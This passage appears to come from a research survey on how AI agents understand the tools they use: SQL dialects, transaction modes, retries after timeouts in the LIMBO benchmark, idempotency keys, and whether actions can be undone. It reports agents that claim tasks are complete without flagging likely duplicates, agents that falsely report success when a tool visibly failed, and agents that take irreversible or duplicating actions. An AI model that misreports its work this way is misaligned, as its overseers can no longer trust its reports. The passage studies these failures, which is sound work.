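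Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 54.6%. It answered 59.8% of the questions correctly in SQLite, 63.8% in Oracle and 37.7% in Teradata, a less common system. Of the questions it got right in SQLite, only 33.7% were also right in all 15 other dialects. That figure overstates the problem, because a single failure in any dialect counts against the question. A model that independently kept 93% of its correct SQLite answers in each of the other dialects would also score about 34%. The gap between Oracle and Teradata is better evidence of uneven knowledge, and Gao and colleagues suggest that models have seen far more Oracle code.

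Perlitz, Venezian and colleagues (2026), in *PolySQL*, tested 16 older models in six SQL dialects and found that accuracy was on average 10.1% lower outside SQLite. When a model was right in SQLite but wrong in another dialect, 61% of the failures were valid queries with altered logic, and only 8% were invalid SQL. A valid query can return a plausible wrong answer, with no syntax error to alert the agent. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation, though, since a change in the prompt can change a model's answer even when it knows both dialects.

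MongoDB stores documents with flexible fields instead of rows in tables, so its rules differ more. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a few documents and a search filter, and asked which documents the filter would match. GPT-5.5 got the whole set right for 92.1% of the 300 filters, Claude Opus 4.8 for 85.1%, a DeepSeek reasoning model for 72.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 70.1%. Three of these models had written the filters, and each mispredicted between 10% and 31% of its own.

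Here the models knew which system they were using, so the experimenters could test for missing rules by supplying them. Adding a sheet of ten rules to the prompt raised Gemini's score to 95.3% and DeepSeek's to 93.3%, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. Across the models, the sheet raised accuracy by 29 points on filters that compare a value with null, MongoDB's marker for an absent value, but by only 8 points on filters that search inside lists of nested documents. Chen and colleagues infer that the models mostly lacked the rule for null, but had trouble applying the rule for nested lists even with it in the prompt.

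They attribute the null errors to intuitions from SQL. Some models read "greater than null" as "not null", when it actually matches nothing. But the same comparison in SQL also returns no rows, so a model that had carried over SQL's rule would have been right. The mistake looks more like a guess from ordinary English than a correct rule applied in the wrong place.

In 63% of its wrong answers, Claude Opus 4.8 listed only some of the matching documents. If it had used the filter to delete documents, it would have deleted more than it expected.

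### One program, two transaction modes

The best test of transactions comes from Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Safe by Accident*. They asked ten models to write code for 24 everyday tasks, such as refunding an order or importing customers. They then crashed each program just before each of its writes, ran it again, and inspected the data.

The database tasks used two modes of `sqlite3`, Python's library for SQLite. In the default mode, the library opens a transaction before the first write, even if the code doesn't explicitly start one. In autocommit mode, it saves each statement's changes immediately. Suppose a program credits a customer with $50, crashes before it marks the order as refunded, and is then run again. In the default mode, the crash undoes the credit because the transaction never finished, so the second run leaves the customer with a single $50 refund. In autocommit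 mode, the credit survives but the order still isn't marked as refunded, so the second run brings the credit to $100.

Of the database programs that never left half-finished changes in the default mode, 54% left them in autocommit mode. Some relied on Python's `with conn:`, which appears to start a transaction but doesn't in autocommit mode. Of the working programs that relied on it, 73% were safe only in the default mode. Programs that opened their own transaction with `BEGIN` never had this problem.

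As in QuoteBench, the experimenters then added one sentence about the environment, this time saying that the connection was in autocommit mode. The share of working database programs that were unsafe in that mode fell from 54% to 25% for four mostly larger and newer models accessed over the internet. For six smaller coding models, the share fell from 78% to 74%, which could be chance. To check that the sentence's content mattered, Mahmud and colleagues also tried one that named the default mode. In the two larger models they tested this way, that sentence lowered the unsafe share by only 5 to 6 points, and naming autocommit lowered it by a further 32 points.

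A model can also fail to use a fact about its environment when it has no reason to act on it. The original prompts didn't mention crashes, so models had little reason to guard against them. Google's Gemma 4 wrote unsafe code 51% of the time when asked for crash safety, 28% when told the mode, and 2% when given both. This is strong evidence that some models know how transactions work but don't use that knowledge unless prompted. However, the evidence covers only one database and code written in a single attempt. An agent that could run its own tests might do better, but it would find nothing wrong if it tested only in the default mode.

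There is much less evidence on isolation. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) checked model-written SQL for conflicts between simultaneous writers, in databases with strict rules about their contents. In one scenario, some answers used a lock that stops only writers who take the same lock, and another answer was a plain update that doesn't take it. If one agent used the lock while another ran the plain update, together they could break the database's rule. The researchers found this by reading the code and did not run it with competing writers. None of these database studies tests whether an agent knows that PostgreSQL and MySQL have different default isolation levels.

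### Git, object stores and Windows

Git benchmarks mostly measure editing and judgement. *GitGoodBench* (Lindenbauer, Bogomolov and Zharov, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could resolve merge conflicts, tidy a series of commits, and divide a large change into sensible commits. The model solved 21% of 120 tasks with specially built tools, and made no meaningful progress in early trials with only a terminal. One difficulty was that commands such as `git rebase -i` wait for input instead of returning a result. GPT-4o is now far behind the best agents, so this score is mainly of historical interest. *Merge-Bench* (2026) has 7,938 real merge conflicts, but tests only whether a model can produce the right merged text.

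A model could do well on both and still not know that a hard reset destroys uncommitted edits, or that a single push can succeed for one branch and fail for another. QuoteBench's Git tasks don't test this knowledge either, because they test whether text reaches Git intact.

None of these benchmarks tests the rules of object stores, although UndoBench, which the next section covers, includes storage tasks alongside Git and databases. They also provide little evidence about Windows. QuoteBench leaves out PowerShell and the older Windows command prompt, and Chu and colleagues discarded Windows recordings. An agent that has learned to quote or escape backticks in Bash would face a different rule in PowerShell, where the backtick is the escape character.

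No study described here tests the same operation in a shell, an object store, Git and a database. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) comes closest. It gave six small open models the same tasks in nine data stores, but did not test them in the other three kinds of system. One task was to clean up the staging data, a copy for testing, in a system that also held the live data.

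Valkey keeps data in memory in numbered databases, and its `FLUSHDB` command empties whichever database the connection is using. Every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the live data. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials that permanently lost protected data, the agent correctly chose `FLUSHDB` to empty staging but ran it while connected to the wrong database.

Such results are hard to compare across systems, because the models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks in Valkey, MongoDB and Kafka, a message-streaming system. An agent that can't get a command to work may do little damage even if it is wrong about what the command does.

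## What agents do when a write may or may not have taken effect

After a timeout, an agent doesn't know whether its command ran, but it still has to decide whether to send it again. Most of the evidence on how agents decide comes from LIMBO, the simulated office in which Li tested nine language models.

### Twelve faults in a simulated office

LIMBO has six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. A typical job is to charge three customers for an invoice and email the finance team. Each instruction ends with a request that every action happen exactly once. The agent can also wait, ask a human operator for help, or finish with a report that lists any operations it is unsure about. The operator looks up what really happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

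Li attaches each fault to a specific write, such as the second charge, so that every model encounters it at the same point. Four of the twelve faults, such as a reply that the service is receiving too many requests, make it clear that the service did nothing. In the other eight, the agent can't tell from the reply whether the write took effect.

| What the agent receives | What happened |
|---|---|
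| Timeout | The request never ran |
| Timeout | The request ran, but the reply got lost |
| Timeout | The request runs 90 seconds after the agent sent it |
| Timeout | The request runs between 40 seconds and two hours after the agent sent it |
| Error 500 (server error) | The request never ran |
| Error 500 | The request ran |
| Timeout on a batch | The first half of the batch ran |
| Success | The network delivered the request twice, and it ran both times |

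The timeout message for a single request is identical, byte for byte, whether or not the request ran. To check that nothing else revealed whether it had run, Li compared agents' first actions after a timeout in the two cases. The actions matched in 87% of pairs, no less often than in two runs of the same case (82%).

A ledger records every effect, and a duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it. This is stricter than checking only the final state, which would pass an agent that charged a customer twice and then refunded one charge.

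### Why checking first is not enough

Suppose an agent charges a customer $40 without an idempotency key, and the request gets stuck on its way to the billing service. The 90-second delay below comes from LIMBO, and the other times are invented.

| Time | What the agent does and sees | Charges if the request got lost | Charges if it is delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Sends the charge | 0 | 0 |
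| 30 s | Gets a timeout | 0 | 0 |
| 35 s | Lists the customer's charges and finds none | 0 | 0 |
| 40 s | Sends the charge again and gets a confirmation | 1 | 1 |
| 90 s | Has moved on to the next task | 1 | 2 |

The customer paid twice even though the agent did what a careful engineer would advise. This is a case of Li's first proposition, the proof that read-backs can't prevent duplicates without a known limit on delays. The full version also allows for queries that lag. Suppose the agent always resends a lost request within *T* seconds of the timeout, a delayed request takes effect δ seconds after the timeout, and queries show an effect only λ seconds after it happens. Until δ + λ seconds after the timeout, every query returns the same answer whether the request was lost or delayed. If *T* is less than δ + λ, the agent therefore resends in both cases, and the customer pays twice when the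 request was only delayed. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the agent then resends with the same probability in both cases.

In the example, *T* is 10 seconds, δ is 60 and λ is zero. Li states the result for δ greater than *T* + λ, although the argument holds whenever δ + λ is greater than *T*.

The difference matters for services whose queries lag. In LIMBO, searches for sent mail lag by 120 seconds, so an original email that goes out at 90 seconds may not appear until 210 seconds. An agent that gets a timeout at 30 seconds, waits the documented two minutes and searches at 150 seconds finds nothing. Li found 123 late-commit episodes in which the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and all ended in a duplicate. Nearly all involved a lagging service, and the agents counted the lag from the error instead of from when the request took effect.

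If the agent instead sends both charges with the key `invoice-118`, it doesn't need to check anything. The service carries out the charge sent at 40 seconds, recognises the key when the original arrives at 90 seconds, and charges nothing more.

Li's second proposition is that resending a request with the same key until a confirmation arrives produces exactly one effect. The request takes effect at least once because the agent keeps sending it until the service confirms it, and no more than once because every copy carries the same key. For this to work, the service must run each key at most once, return the original result for repeats, and resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

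### What the models did

When the reply to a write was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the write in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before resending. They did so more often after a misleading error 500, in 8% of episodes. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, had duplicate rates of 18% and 47% for the same two faults.

These precautions did little against the other faults. The strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of episodes with a late commit and 74% of those with redelivery, where the network delivers a request twice. The first column of figures below combines lost replies, misleading errors and half-finished batches.

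| Duplicate rate in LIMBO | Faults a read-back can settle | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 (incomplete run) | 83% | 84% | 85% |

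The figures for redelivery are nearly the same for every recent model because the agent has no sign that anything went wrong. It gets an ordinary success message while the service runs the request twice. The agent avoids a duplicate only if it attached a key in advance or the operation is safe to repeat. In LIMBO's standard version, only billing and one social network accept keys.

Agents have more choice when a write commits late. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn, and the post timed out. The model listed the recent posts, didn't find its own, and published again, so two announcements appeared once the original arrived. GPT-6 Astra, given the same task and fault, also checked the list, but then asked the operator and ended with a single post. A request delayed by 90 seconds arrives well before the operator answers. Across all models, 99% of the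 84 late-commit episodes in which the agent never resent the write ended with exactly one effect.

Li also estimated how much the model and the tool contract each contribute to predicting a duplicate. For faults that a read-back can settle, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variance and the contract for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%, with the rest due to the type of fault. Li's planned analysis combined all the faults and gave 36% for the contract and 9% for the model. Li added the split afterwards, which is reasonable because the proofs predict a difference between the two groups. But the model still matters for late commits, where the duplicate rate ranged from 25% to 72% among the six strongest models. The 8% averages late commits with redelivery, where no model can do better than another without keys.

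The harness made almost no difference. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes, Codex CLI and a minimal harness all had duplicate rates between 26% and 30%. But when Li added software that silently retried failed requests, as many client libraries do, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. When a reply was lost, the software repeated a request that had already taken effect, creating a duplicate before the model saw anything.

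### When a read-back does harm

Agents created fewer duplicates when they had no way to check whether a write had taken effect. Among the strongest models, writes that didn't accept keys ended in duplicates 28% of the time when the service's queries were always up to date, 31% when they lagged, and 13% when no query existed. These figures cover lost replies, misleading errors, half-finished batches and late commits. Without a query, the agents asked the operator in 87% of episodes. When a query existed, they usually trusted its result, even though it couldn't show a request that was still on its way.

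Not every read-back is harmful. For lost replies alone, agents that checked before resending had a duplicate rate of 0.8% with up-to-date queries and 13.4% with lagging ones. The advantage of having no query also depends on LIMBO's operator, who always knows the truth, and on a single social network that offers no way to list posts. In a company where nobody tells the agent whether a post went through, it would have to leave the post unconfirmed or guess.

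A promise to check can have the same effect as an unreliable query. Li tested a design proposed by Mansoor and colleagues, in which a protective layer between the model and its tools checks whether a write took effect before allowing a repeat. After an unclear error, the model received a message that the layer would check before any identical retry. When writes committed late, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and checked and resent in 88% instead of 59%. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the layer's check couldn't detect delayed requests either. The model seems to have relied on the promise and dropped a more cautious strategy that had been working. The same layer helped MAI-Code, which often didn't check at all, and raised its exactly-once success across all faults from 59% to 76%.

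An empty list in LIMBO can mean either "not yet" or "never". *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) gives agents an authoritative query that distinguishes the two. The agent works for a shop and has to decide whether to ship an order while the payment is still pending and the shop's four record systems may contradict each other. The query returns "unknown" until the payment has gone through or failed. Three Gemini models used it in 99.6% of episodes and took an irreversible step too early in 0.4%. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 93% of cases exactly right, the same share as a hand-written rule never to ship before the query gives a definite answer.

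The test was small, with 86 episodes per model, and the prompt included an explanation that a submitted payment has no outcome until the processor produces one. Still, it suggests that agents will wait when a tool's output shows that an outcome is pending. But waiting can cost money. When the payment's outcome came only after the shipping deadline, the hand-written rule never got the case exactly right and lost an average of $245 per case.

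### What idempotency keys changed

To isolate the effect of the contract, Li changed LIMBO so that every write that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key, and added a sentence about the key to each tool's description. The duplicate rate for the four models in this test fell from 28% to 4% overall, from 61% to 9% for late commits, and from 74% to 7% for redelivery. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes with no further prompting.

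The remaining duplicates after late commits came from agents using the keys wrongly. In 432 cases, the agent resent a delayed request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 others, the agent had sent the first request without a key. About two thirds of those ended in duplicates, because a key on the second request can't protect against a first request that has none. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

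Software can create the keys instead, but it has to decide what counts as the same request. If it computes the key from the task and the contents of the request, two identical charges that the customer intended get the same key, and the service carries out only one. Mansoor and colleagues also include the time period, which gives charges made in different periods different keys. The software then has to keep the original key for retries, since recalculating it in the next period would give a different one.

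Waiting can replace keys only if delays are short and predictable. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds and then checking succeeded in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour succeeded in only 84%, and the average job took 50 simulated minutes. Under the same delays, having the protective layer attach keys automatically succeeded in 94% of episodes, and the average job took a minute and a half.

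*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a different set of tasks. It ran each task twice, once normally and once with a lost reply, to separate agents that couldn't do the task from agents that couldn't recover. In the main study, the agents completed 84% of the normal runs and recovered in 47% of the cases where the normal run had succeeded. But the models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are small and old. In the simplest condition, a script also resent every failed call up to three times, so the duplicates in 53% of those trials show the effect of automatic retries and are weak evidence about what a model would choose.

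In the follow-up with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the software attached idempotency keys to every write. When only some services honoured the keys, the agents recovered in 33% of cases. When all the services did, recovery rose to 97% and there were no duplicates. Most of the 21 remaining failures occurred because the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

Keys didn't help when an operation with several steps stopped halfway. Sah and colleagues tested four such operations, and the agents never recovered, with or without keys on each call. Checking before retrying raised the recovery rate to 26%, but it solved only one of the four, a cloud deployment where a query showed that the new service was already running. In the Git task, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt. In the storage task, the uploaded parts didn't show up when the agent looked for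 the finished object, so it uploaded everything again. Li's second proposition doesn't apply to these cases because it assumes that a service can resume an interrupted batch.

### Knowing the rule and acting on it

Li also varied what the agents read about their tools. Removing the notes on how long queries lag raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34%. The lag differs between services, so agents can't be expected to know it from training. Adding a warning to each write that it was not idempotent made no real difference (24%), presumably because the models had already learned that sending an email twice produces two emails.

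Removing the sentence that asked for every action to happen exactly once raised the duplicate rate on faults that a read-back can settle from 12% to 22%, even though the sentence contained no information about any tool. Almost all of the increase came from weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the strongest models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. The weaker models were evidently able to check before resending but often did so only when the prompt included that sentence. The duplicate rate for late commits also rose, from 58% to 71%, while the rate for redelivery barely changed.

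These figures suggest that LIMBO's main results are a little optimistic, since few real users would think to add that sentence. Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) tested five models with timeouts that looked the same whether or not the request had taken effect. According to Li, when the models had neither a status query nor a stable key, about half the time they sent the request again without checking.

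Even with all the rules in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna's choices depended on the label of an invalid extra key, and Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with new wordings. Luna recovered safely in 27 of 120 decisions when the label called it some kind of "recovery key", in 93 of 120 when the label called it unrelated, and in 113 of 120 when the label was a neutral "key string". The unrelated labels produced no duplicates, but in the remaining 27 decisions with those labels, Luna left the job unresolved even though it could have finished safely. A test that counted only duplicates would have rated the neutral and unrelated labels equally.

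The order of the options affected the model's choices too. In a second experiment, no key was available and an empty read-back was the only evidence. Liu and colleagues' standard allows a retry only with a valid key or proof that the original request has ended without an effect and can't take effect later, so an empty read-back doesn't justify one. GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 38 of 48 decisions when "retry" came first in the list, and in 139 of 144 when it came later. The prompt didn't explain how reliable the read-back was, so these choices may partly reflect different guesses about that. But an option's position in the list gives no information about the tool, so it wouldn't have affected a model that acted only on its expectations of the tool.

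GPT-5.6 Sol declined to retry in all 128 decisions in one of Liu and colleagues' supporting tests, but it duplicated 65% of late commits in LIMBO. The tasks and settings differed, so the comparison is imperfect. In LIMBO, the model had a whole job to finish and up to 40 tool calls, and it may be easier to leave a single question open than to hand in an unfinished job. A test that asks for one decision can therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

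### Leaving the work undone

Agents can also fail in ways other than making duplicates after an unclear reply. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on 12 tasks that required a change such as a booking or a refund. The first attempt at the change returned an ambiguous status, and in half of the episodes the change had not taken effect. Agents reached the goal in only 14 of 180 episodes when the change had not taken effect, compared with 67 of 180 when it had and 70 of 180 with ordinary replies.

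In 235 of the 310 episodes in which the status left it unclear whether a write had taken effect, the agent neither successfully checked the affected item nor successfully repeated the operation. In 214 of those 235, it went on to submit its work as usual. When the write had not taken effect, no episode without a successful check or repeat reached the goal.

Several of these models were weak in general, and three of the 15 completed none of the benchmark's ordinary tasks. But even the two best, which each completed 11 of the 12 tasks with ordinary replies, completed only 11 and 12 of the 24 episodes with ambiguous replies. In LIMBO, by contrast, agents completed 99% of tasks when the request had never run. Some of this gap must come from differences between the models, but the replies also differed. A timeout looks like a failure and prompts another attempt, whereas an agent can accept an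 ambiguous status as good enough. Zhu and colleagues' results would have looked almost normal if they had tested only cases where the change had gone through.

### Reports that nothing went wrong

In LIMBO's main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced a duplicate. In 80% of them, the agent reported the task as completed and listed no operation as uncertain, so a person reading its report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

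Not all of these reports are dishonest. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) counts a report as overclaiming only if evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it. After a redelivered request, the agent has seen only one success message. After a late commit, it has seen a timeout, an empty list and a confirmation. The agent has no evidence of a duplicate in either case, although the timeout in the second is a good reason to mention that there may be one.

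Agents sometimes report success when they can see that a tool has failed. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark that tested only for this, and found false reports of success in 22.8% of responses. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, and a fixed structure for stating the evidence reduced it to 0.8%. A similar structure might get agents to list more uncertain operations in LIMBO, but it couldn't make them report a duplicate they had no sign of.

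### Which errors better knowledge would prevent

To decide whether an error came from a wrong tool model, one can compare the agent's actions with what an agent that knew the contract perfectly would have done after the same replies. In one LIMBO episode, sending an email returned error 500 although the email had gone out, and GPT-5.4 mini sent it again at once without searching the Sent folder. An agent that knew the contract would not have done this, nor would it have left the key off a first request or made up a new key for a retry. The agents that made these mistakes either had a wrong tool model or had a correct one and didn't use it. Since one sentence in the instructions prevented so many of the weaker models' duplicates, failure to use what they knew probably accounts for a large share of the mistakes.

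Late commits are harder to classify, because an agent that knew the contract perfectly, and so knew that an empty list doesn't rule out a second charge, might still decide to resend. Suppose that 5 of every 100 requests that time out and then appear to be absent are only delayed. Always resending completes all 100 tasks but causes five duplicates, while never resending avoids duplicates but leaves 95 tasks undone until somebody follows up. Resending is clearly better for a reminder email, but asking first is better for a large bank transfer. Li found no sign that agents made this distinction. They repeated irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of cases and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

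So a duplicate after a late commit doesn't show that the agent misunderstood the tool. The agent may have wrongly treated the empty list as proof that the request had failed, and the best sign of this is a final report that doesn't mention the timeout. Li also chose how often late commits occurred in the simulations, so the 56% is not an estimate of how often agents charge people twice in practice, which depends on how often real requests arrive late.

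Redelivery on a service without keys is the clearest case of a duplicate that an agent's knowledge can't prevent. Li gave agents an idealised protective layer that could detect requests still in transit and block any repeat of one that was going to succeed. Even with this layer, exactly-once success reached only 87%, and nearly all of the remaining duplicates came from redelivery on services without keys. If the request was a payment, an agent that knew about redelivery could list the charges and refund the extra one, but only after the customer had paid twice.

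## Whether it is known in advance which actions can be undone

An agent that charges a customer twice can refund one of the charges, but it can't take back an email that sent the customer list to a stranger. If it knew beforehand which actions can be undone, it could decide when to make a copy, ask first or not act. However, there is little evidence on how well language models can tell this in advance.

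### Restoring, compensating and disclosing

Exact restoration returns everything an action changed to its earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for it. Somebody must have recorded the whole earlier state, the agent must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed version. If an agent puts a wrong sales figure on a shop's public website, a saved copy satisfies only the first condition. The third fails if, for example, a supplier has already ordered stock because of the wrong figure.

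Compensation offsets an effect without erasing it. After a refund, the customer has the money back, but the statement shows two extra entries. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give a formal version of the difference. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) = id

which means that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as if nothing had happened. A compensable action has no such inverse, but some later action leads to an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. No amount of planning skill removes that fee once the agent has bought the ticket, though a different tool might offer free cancellation.

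Disclosure is irreversible, since deleting a message from the server doesn't make its readers forget it.

Reversibility also depends on who is trying to undo the action, and when. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) calls a write irreversible if the agent has no operation that would restore the earlier state using the information it holds at that moment. By this definition, the same deletion is reversible for an agent that kept a copy and irreversible for one that didn't. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), a study of actions in phone apps, gives examples of actions that become harder or impossible to undo with time. Some apps let users retract a message for only two minutes, and a customer can cancel an order before it ships but has to return the goods afterwards.

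Some actions can't be fully undone even when the agent can reset every field it changed. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) gives the example of a change to a company's systems that needed a board's approval. The agent can restore the old value, but it will still have made the change without approval.

### What a tool's description declares

MCP, the standard for linking tools to language models, lets a tool's developer attach four yes-or-no hints about how the tool behaves.

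| Hint | What it indicates | Value if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True |

Under the defaults, a client should treat a tool without hints as one that may destroy data and is unsafe to repeat. Many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they follow the defaults.

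The hints come from the same server as the tool, so a malicious or carelessly written server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The protocol therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. The project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) advises developers to use the hints for decisions such as when to show a warning, and to put guarantees in the software that runs the tool.

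Even accurate hints don't indicate whether an agent can undo a call. Sending an email only adds something, so a developer could reasonably mark it as not destructive, yet nobody can recall the email. Deleting an object from an S3 bucket would ordinarily be called destructive, but the owner can recover the object if the bucket keeps old versions. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) reports a proposal for a `reversibleHint`, but a fixed yes or no would be wrong for some buckets because recovery depends on the bucket's versioning setting.

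### How far the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes instead. With AI assistance, they assigned a draft class to each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers.

| Class | What recovery requires | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | 333 | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen changed | 31 | Making a Git commit |
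| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | 18 | Creating a SQLite table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Removing files from Git's index |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | 115 | Running any SQL statement that writes |

A tool's class covers its broadest use, and extra rules can lower the class for particular arguments. Under the suggested policy, an agent can act alone in the first two classes but needs approval or an agreed budget for R2, approval for each action in R3, and explicit authorisation for R4.

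To compare this registry with the MCP hints, Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that deals with the outside world became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. The two labels differed for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints. The hints can't mark a tool as compensable, so the labels differed for all 13 compensable tools in the comparison. For 20 tools, the hints would have let the agent proceed where the registry required approval, and for 41 the reverse was true.

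They also compared the registry with human ratings by Sufi, one of the two authors, who rated 148 of 150 tools and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Most of the disagreement was in the middle classes. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry placed in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in R1, R2 or R3. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool by design, so it exaggerates the overall disagreement. Weighting each class by how common it is in the registry would give a match rate of about 74%.

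This was not an independent check, because Sufi approved AI-suggested ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The ratings differed partly over whether notifying other people counts as an effect, and whether recovery counts if somebody else has to carry it out. Two people could therefore agree on what a tool does and still classify it differently.

Both comparisons check one label against another. They don't measure what an agent believes about a tool, and a mismatch doesn't show which label is wrong.

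Whether an action can be undone can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page changes nothing locally, but if the agent has just read private data, it could leak some of that data in the web address. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats a request to an unapproved outside address as irreversible once the agent has read data. They used recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Asking for approval before every write would have caught 18 of these actions, while their rule caught all 29. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the rule raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. But all 11 extra catches came from counting web requests as possible leaks, and nobody reran the agents to see what they would have done after a refusal.

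### When the undo command does not undo

Labels are reliable only if the recovery procedures behind them work, so Waghmare and Sufi ran some of these procedures on real tools and compared the state before and after. They tried 16 situations in Git and SQLite, each with two different texts.

The registry classes a Git commit as restorable because a soft reset reverses it. The command `git reset --soft HEAD~1` moves the branch back by one commit and leaves the index and the files unchanged. Running it after an ordinary commit restored everything that was measured.

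The documented recovery procedure, a soft reset, failed when the commit had completed a merge. While a merge is unfinished, Git keeps three files that record which commit is being merged, the planned message and the merge options. Committing removes these files, and the soft reset doesn't restore them. The branch, the index and the working files all looked exactly as they had before the commit, so an agent that checked only those would conclude that the undo had worked. If it then committed again, Git would record an ordinary commit with no link to the other branch. A later merge of that branch could bring back conflicts that somebody had already resolved. Another recovery procedure might avoid this.

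`HEAD~1` also refers to whatever commit comes before the latest one. If a colleague has committed since the agent did, the reset removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's mistake in place.

In SQLite, dropping a newly created table normally restored the database to its original state. But if the table used `AUTOINCREMENT`, which numbers rows automatically, SQLite had also created an internal table called `sqlite_sequence`, which remained, empty, after the drop. The leftover table is harmless for most purposes, which is why the registry classes table creation as compensable. The outcome was worse if someone had added a row to the new table before the agent dropped it, because the drop deleted that row even though the database then matched its original state exactly.

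| Action | Attempted undo | Earlier state restored? | Later work kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commit | Soft reset | Yes | No later work |
| Commit that completes a merge | Soft reset | No, the merge files are missing | No later work |
| Commit, then a colleague's commit | Soft reset by one commit | No | No, the colleague's commit leaves the branch |
| New SQLite table | Drop the table | Yes | No later work |
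| New table with `AUTOINCREMENT` | Drop the table | No, an empty internal table remains | No later work |
| New table, then a colleague's row | Drop the table | Yes | No |
| Changed row, then a change to another row | Write back the old value if the row is unchanged | The agent's row only | Yes |

A check that compares the final state with the original database would pass the case in which the colleague lost a row and fail the last case, in which the undo did what everyone would want. Let *S* be the original state, *A* the agent's mistaken change and *B* a colleague's later change. The current state is *B*(*A*(*S*)). Restoring a backup gives *S*, but the owner wants *B*(*S*), the original plus the colleague's change. These are the same only if nobody else has changed anything.

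Tests on text files gave the same result. When a colleague had edited the file after the agent, restoring the agent's backup erased the colleague's work every time. A second procedure did not restore any file that had changed since the agent's edit, which preserved the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which uses the original text to separate the two sets of changes, removed the mistake and kept the colleague's work when the edits were in different paragraphs. If both had edited the same line, it left the file for a person to resolve, because *B*(*S*) then has no clear meaning.

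A database can apply the same caution to a single row. Suppose an agent has wrongly changed the sales figure from 100 to 120 and has kept a note of both values. It can send:

```
UPDATE report SET amount = 100
WHERE part = 'sales' AND amount = 120;
```

If a colleague has since corrected the figure to 125, the statement matches no rows and the 125 stays. The registry classes the tool that runs such statements as irreversible because it commits each one immediately, so a later `ROLLBACK` cannot undo it. Saving the old value first still made this change recoverable.

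Waghmare and Sufi chose these situations to probe weak points, so the results don't show how often undo commands fail in practice. They also tested only changes that the colleague made before the undo began, not during it.

Knowing the exact action isn't always enough to predict whether it can be undone. In tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The browsers were controlled in different ways, which may explain part of the difference between them.

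### Whether models can tell

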